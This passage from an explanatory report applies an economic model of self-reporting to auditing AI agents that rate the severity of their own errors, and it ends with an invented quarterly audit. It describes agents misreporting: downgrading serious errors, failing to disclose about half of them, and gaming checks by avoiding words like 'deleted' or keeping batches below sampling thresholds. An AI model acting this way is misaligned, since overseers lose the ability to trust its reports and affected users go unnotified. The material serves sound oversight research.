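If a person loses 10 points for reporting an offence (*r*) and 100 for being caught (*s*), reporting is worthwhile once inspectors examine at least 10% of people (*p*). The authority can inspect fewer people if it raises the penalty: inspecting 5% with a penalty of 200 has the same effect as inspecting 20% with a penalty of 50. If inspectors overlook a share *q* of the offences they examine, the condition becomes *r* ≤ *p*(1 − *q*)*s*, so the authority has to inspect more people or raise the penalty to compensate.

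People consider the penalty when they decide whether to break a rule, so waiving it for those who report would encourage offences. Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme therefore sets *r*, the penalty for reporting, equal to *ps*, the expected penalty for staying silent. The average penalty for breaking the rule is then the same as it would be without self-reporting, and the authority saves the cost of inspecting everyone who reports. Likewise, an agent's honest report should not cancel the penalty for the damage. The job's score can still fall for the missing records, as long as it doesn't fall further because the agent called the loss serious.

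When offences differ in seriousness, the authority should inspect the mildest reports most often. Let *r*ᵢ be the penalty for reporting class *i*, *R* the penalty for reporting the gravest class, and *S* the highest total penalty available. The inspection rate for each class is

***p*ᵢ = (*R* − *r*ᵢ) / (*S* − *r*ᵢ)**

With invented penalties and *S* = 50, the rates for an agent would be:

| What the agent reports | Penalty for the report | Share to audit |
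|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 20% |
| Trivial | 1 | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 15% |
| Serious | 6 | 9% |
| Critical | 10 | 0% |

Another reason to include jobs with empty logs is that an agent that reported nothing could have left out an error of any severity. If an agent reported a critical error, it cannot have left out a more serious one.

Deterring an agent from downgrading its errors takes far more auditing than measuring how often it does so. If all 10,000 entries were rated minor, a 15% audit would require re-rating 1,500 of them, five times as many as the sample that put the downgrade rate below 1%. An operator with a small audit budget can still measure the rate, but the audit is unlikely to deter the agent.

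Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people fail to report their own offences. The penalty may not be reduced enough for those who report, people may not know the rules or the risk of getting caught, and some know that their own offence is especially hard to detect. Agents could also report less when an error is hard to detect, if training has taught them which errors leave a trace. The chance of detection therefore has to be high enough for each kind of error, not just on average.

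The model also implies that if the incentives work perfectly, every guilty person reports, so an inspection can only find someone guilty by mistake. Honest raters often disagree about severity, so the operator should reserve heavy penalties for clear cases, such as an entry that the agent's own tool results contradict.

### What counts as a penalty for an agent

An agent can't be fined, so the operator has to use other consequences, such as reducing the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for every deletion. This protects users even if it doesn't change how the agent rates its errors. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that warning the agent in advance may achieve little.

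A company can also refuse to release a version that downgrades too many errors. The company is only choosing between versions, so the agent doesn't have to respond to anything. The choice could matter a great deal if severity ratings vary as much between training runs as admissions of failure did in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Lower scores in training come closest to the penalties in Kaplow and Shavell's model. But an operator can't simply audit rarely and punish severely, because GRPO in its usual form divides each attempt's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. A penalty ten times as large also makes the spread up to ten times as large, so the training step barely changes. If 4 of 16 attempts downgrade an error, checks have to catch about 23% of the downgrades before training stops reinforcing them, however severe the penalty is.

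### The risk of training on audit results

Once audit results affect training, the agent learns from what auditors notice. It may learn to rate errors accurately, or to write entries that auditors don't question. For example, it could leave out row counts, avoid the word "deleted", or keep each batch below the size at which entries are heavily sampled. Agents already adapt to checks in this way, as the contract reviewer did when it replaced "high risk" with "elevated concern" to satisfy a script.

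Auditors can also lose this evidence. Notes like those in *Infinity Machine* are useful because the agents wrote them freely. If admitting an exploit in a notebook lowers an agent's score, training makes such admissions rarer, whether or not it reduces the exploits.

The best protection is probably a second audit that never feeds into training and uses different raters and a purely random sample. If the share of serious errors that the agent underrates falls from 40% to 5% in the training audit but only to 35% in the separate one, the agent has mostly learned to satisfy the first group of raters. The comparison stops being valid if the company keeps adjusting its training until the second audit also looks good. No study described here has tested this on severity ratings.

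### A worked audit report

An audit report has to state the standard its raters used, because the result can depend more on that standard than on the agent. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by AI scribes, tools that summarize medical consultations. Changing only the review standard moved the share of notes with a flagged problem from 28% to 97%. The study also criticizes a vendor's published accuracy figure of 90.2%, which counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical, a threshold that readers could not infer from the number alone.

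The following invented report covers one quarter of the database agent's work. Two people re-rated each entry under the company's written criteria without seeing the agent's rating.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors the agent rated trivial or minor | 10,000 |
| Deletions and outside recipients (1,000 entries) | 200 re-rated, 28 serious or critical |
| All other entries (9,000) | 400 re-rated, 2 serious or critical |
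| Estimated serious errors below the threshold | 28 × 5 + 2 × 22.5 = 185 (95% interval about 130 to 310) |
| Errors the agent disclosed | 250 re-rated, 200 serious or critical, 50 lesser |
| Missed-disclosure rate | 185/385 = 48% (95% interval about 39% to 61%) |
| Planted serious entries | Raters caught 18 of 20 |
| Jobs with no logged errors (3,000) | 100 checked, no serious error found; upper limit 3%, or 90 jobs |

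The agent failed to disclose about half of its serious errors. The raters missed two of the planted entries, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two serious errors sampled from the 9,000 ordinary entries, because each represents 22.5 errors in the estimate. The agent underrated about 185 serious errors but overrated only 50 lesser ones, so disagreements with the raters that were equally likely to go either way don't explain the result. The agent rates its errors more leniently than the company's criteria allow, though the audit can't show whether the disclosure rule is the reason.

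Before the audit, the company had decided that the agent would no longer decide which errors to disclose if the lower end of the interval exceeded 20%. The lower end was 39%, so an independent rater now reviews every deletion and every message to an outside recipient, however the agent rates the error. The rater reviews about 11 cases a day under this rule, which would have covered an estimated 140 of the 185 undisclosed errors.

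The agent keeps control of the other entries for now. They contain an estimated 45 undisclosed serious errors, but the true number could be from about 5 to 160, so the company will take most of next quarter's sample from that group. It also notifies the users affected by the 30 errors in this sample, who should have been told when the errors happened.
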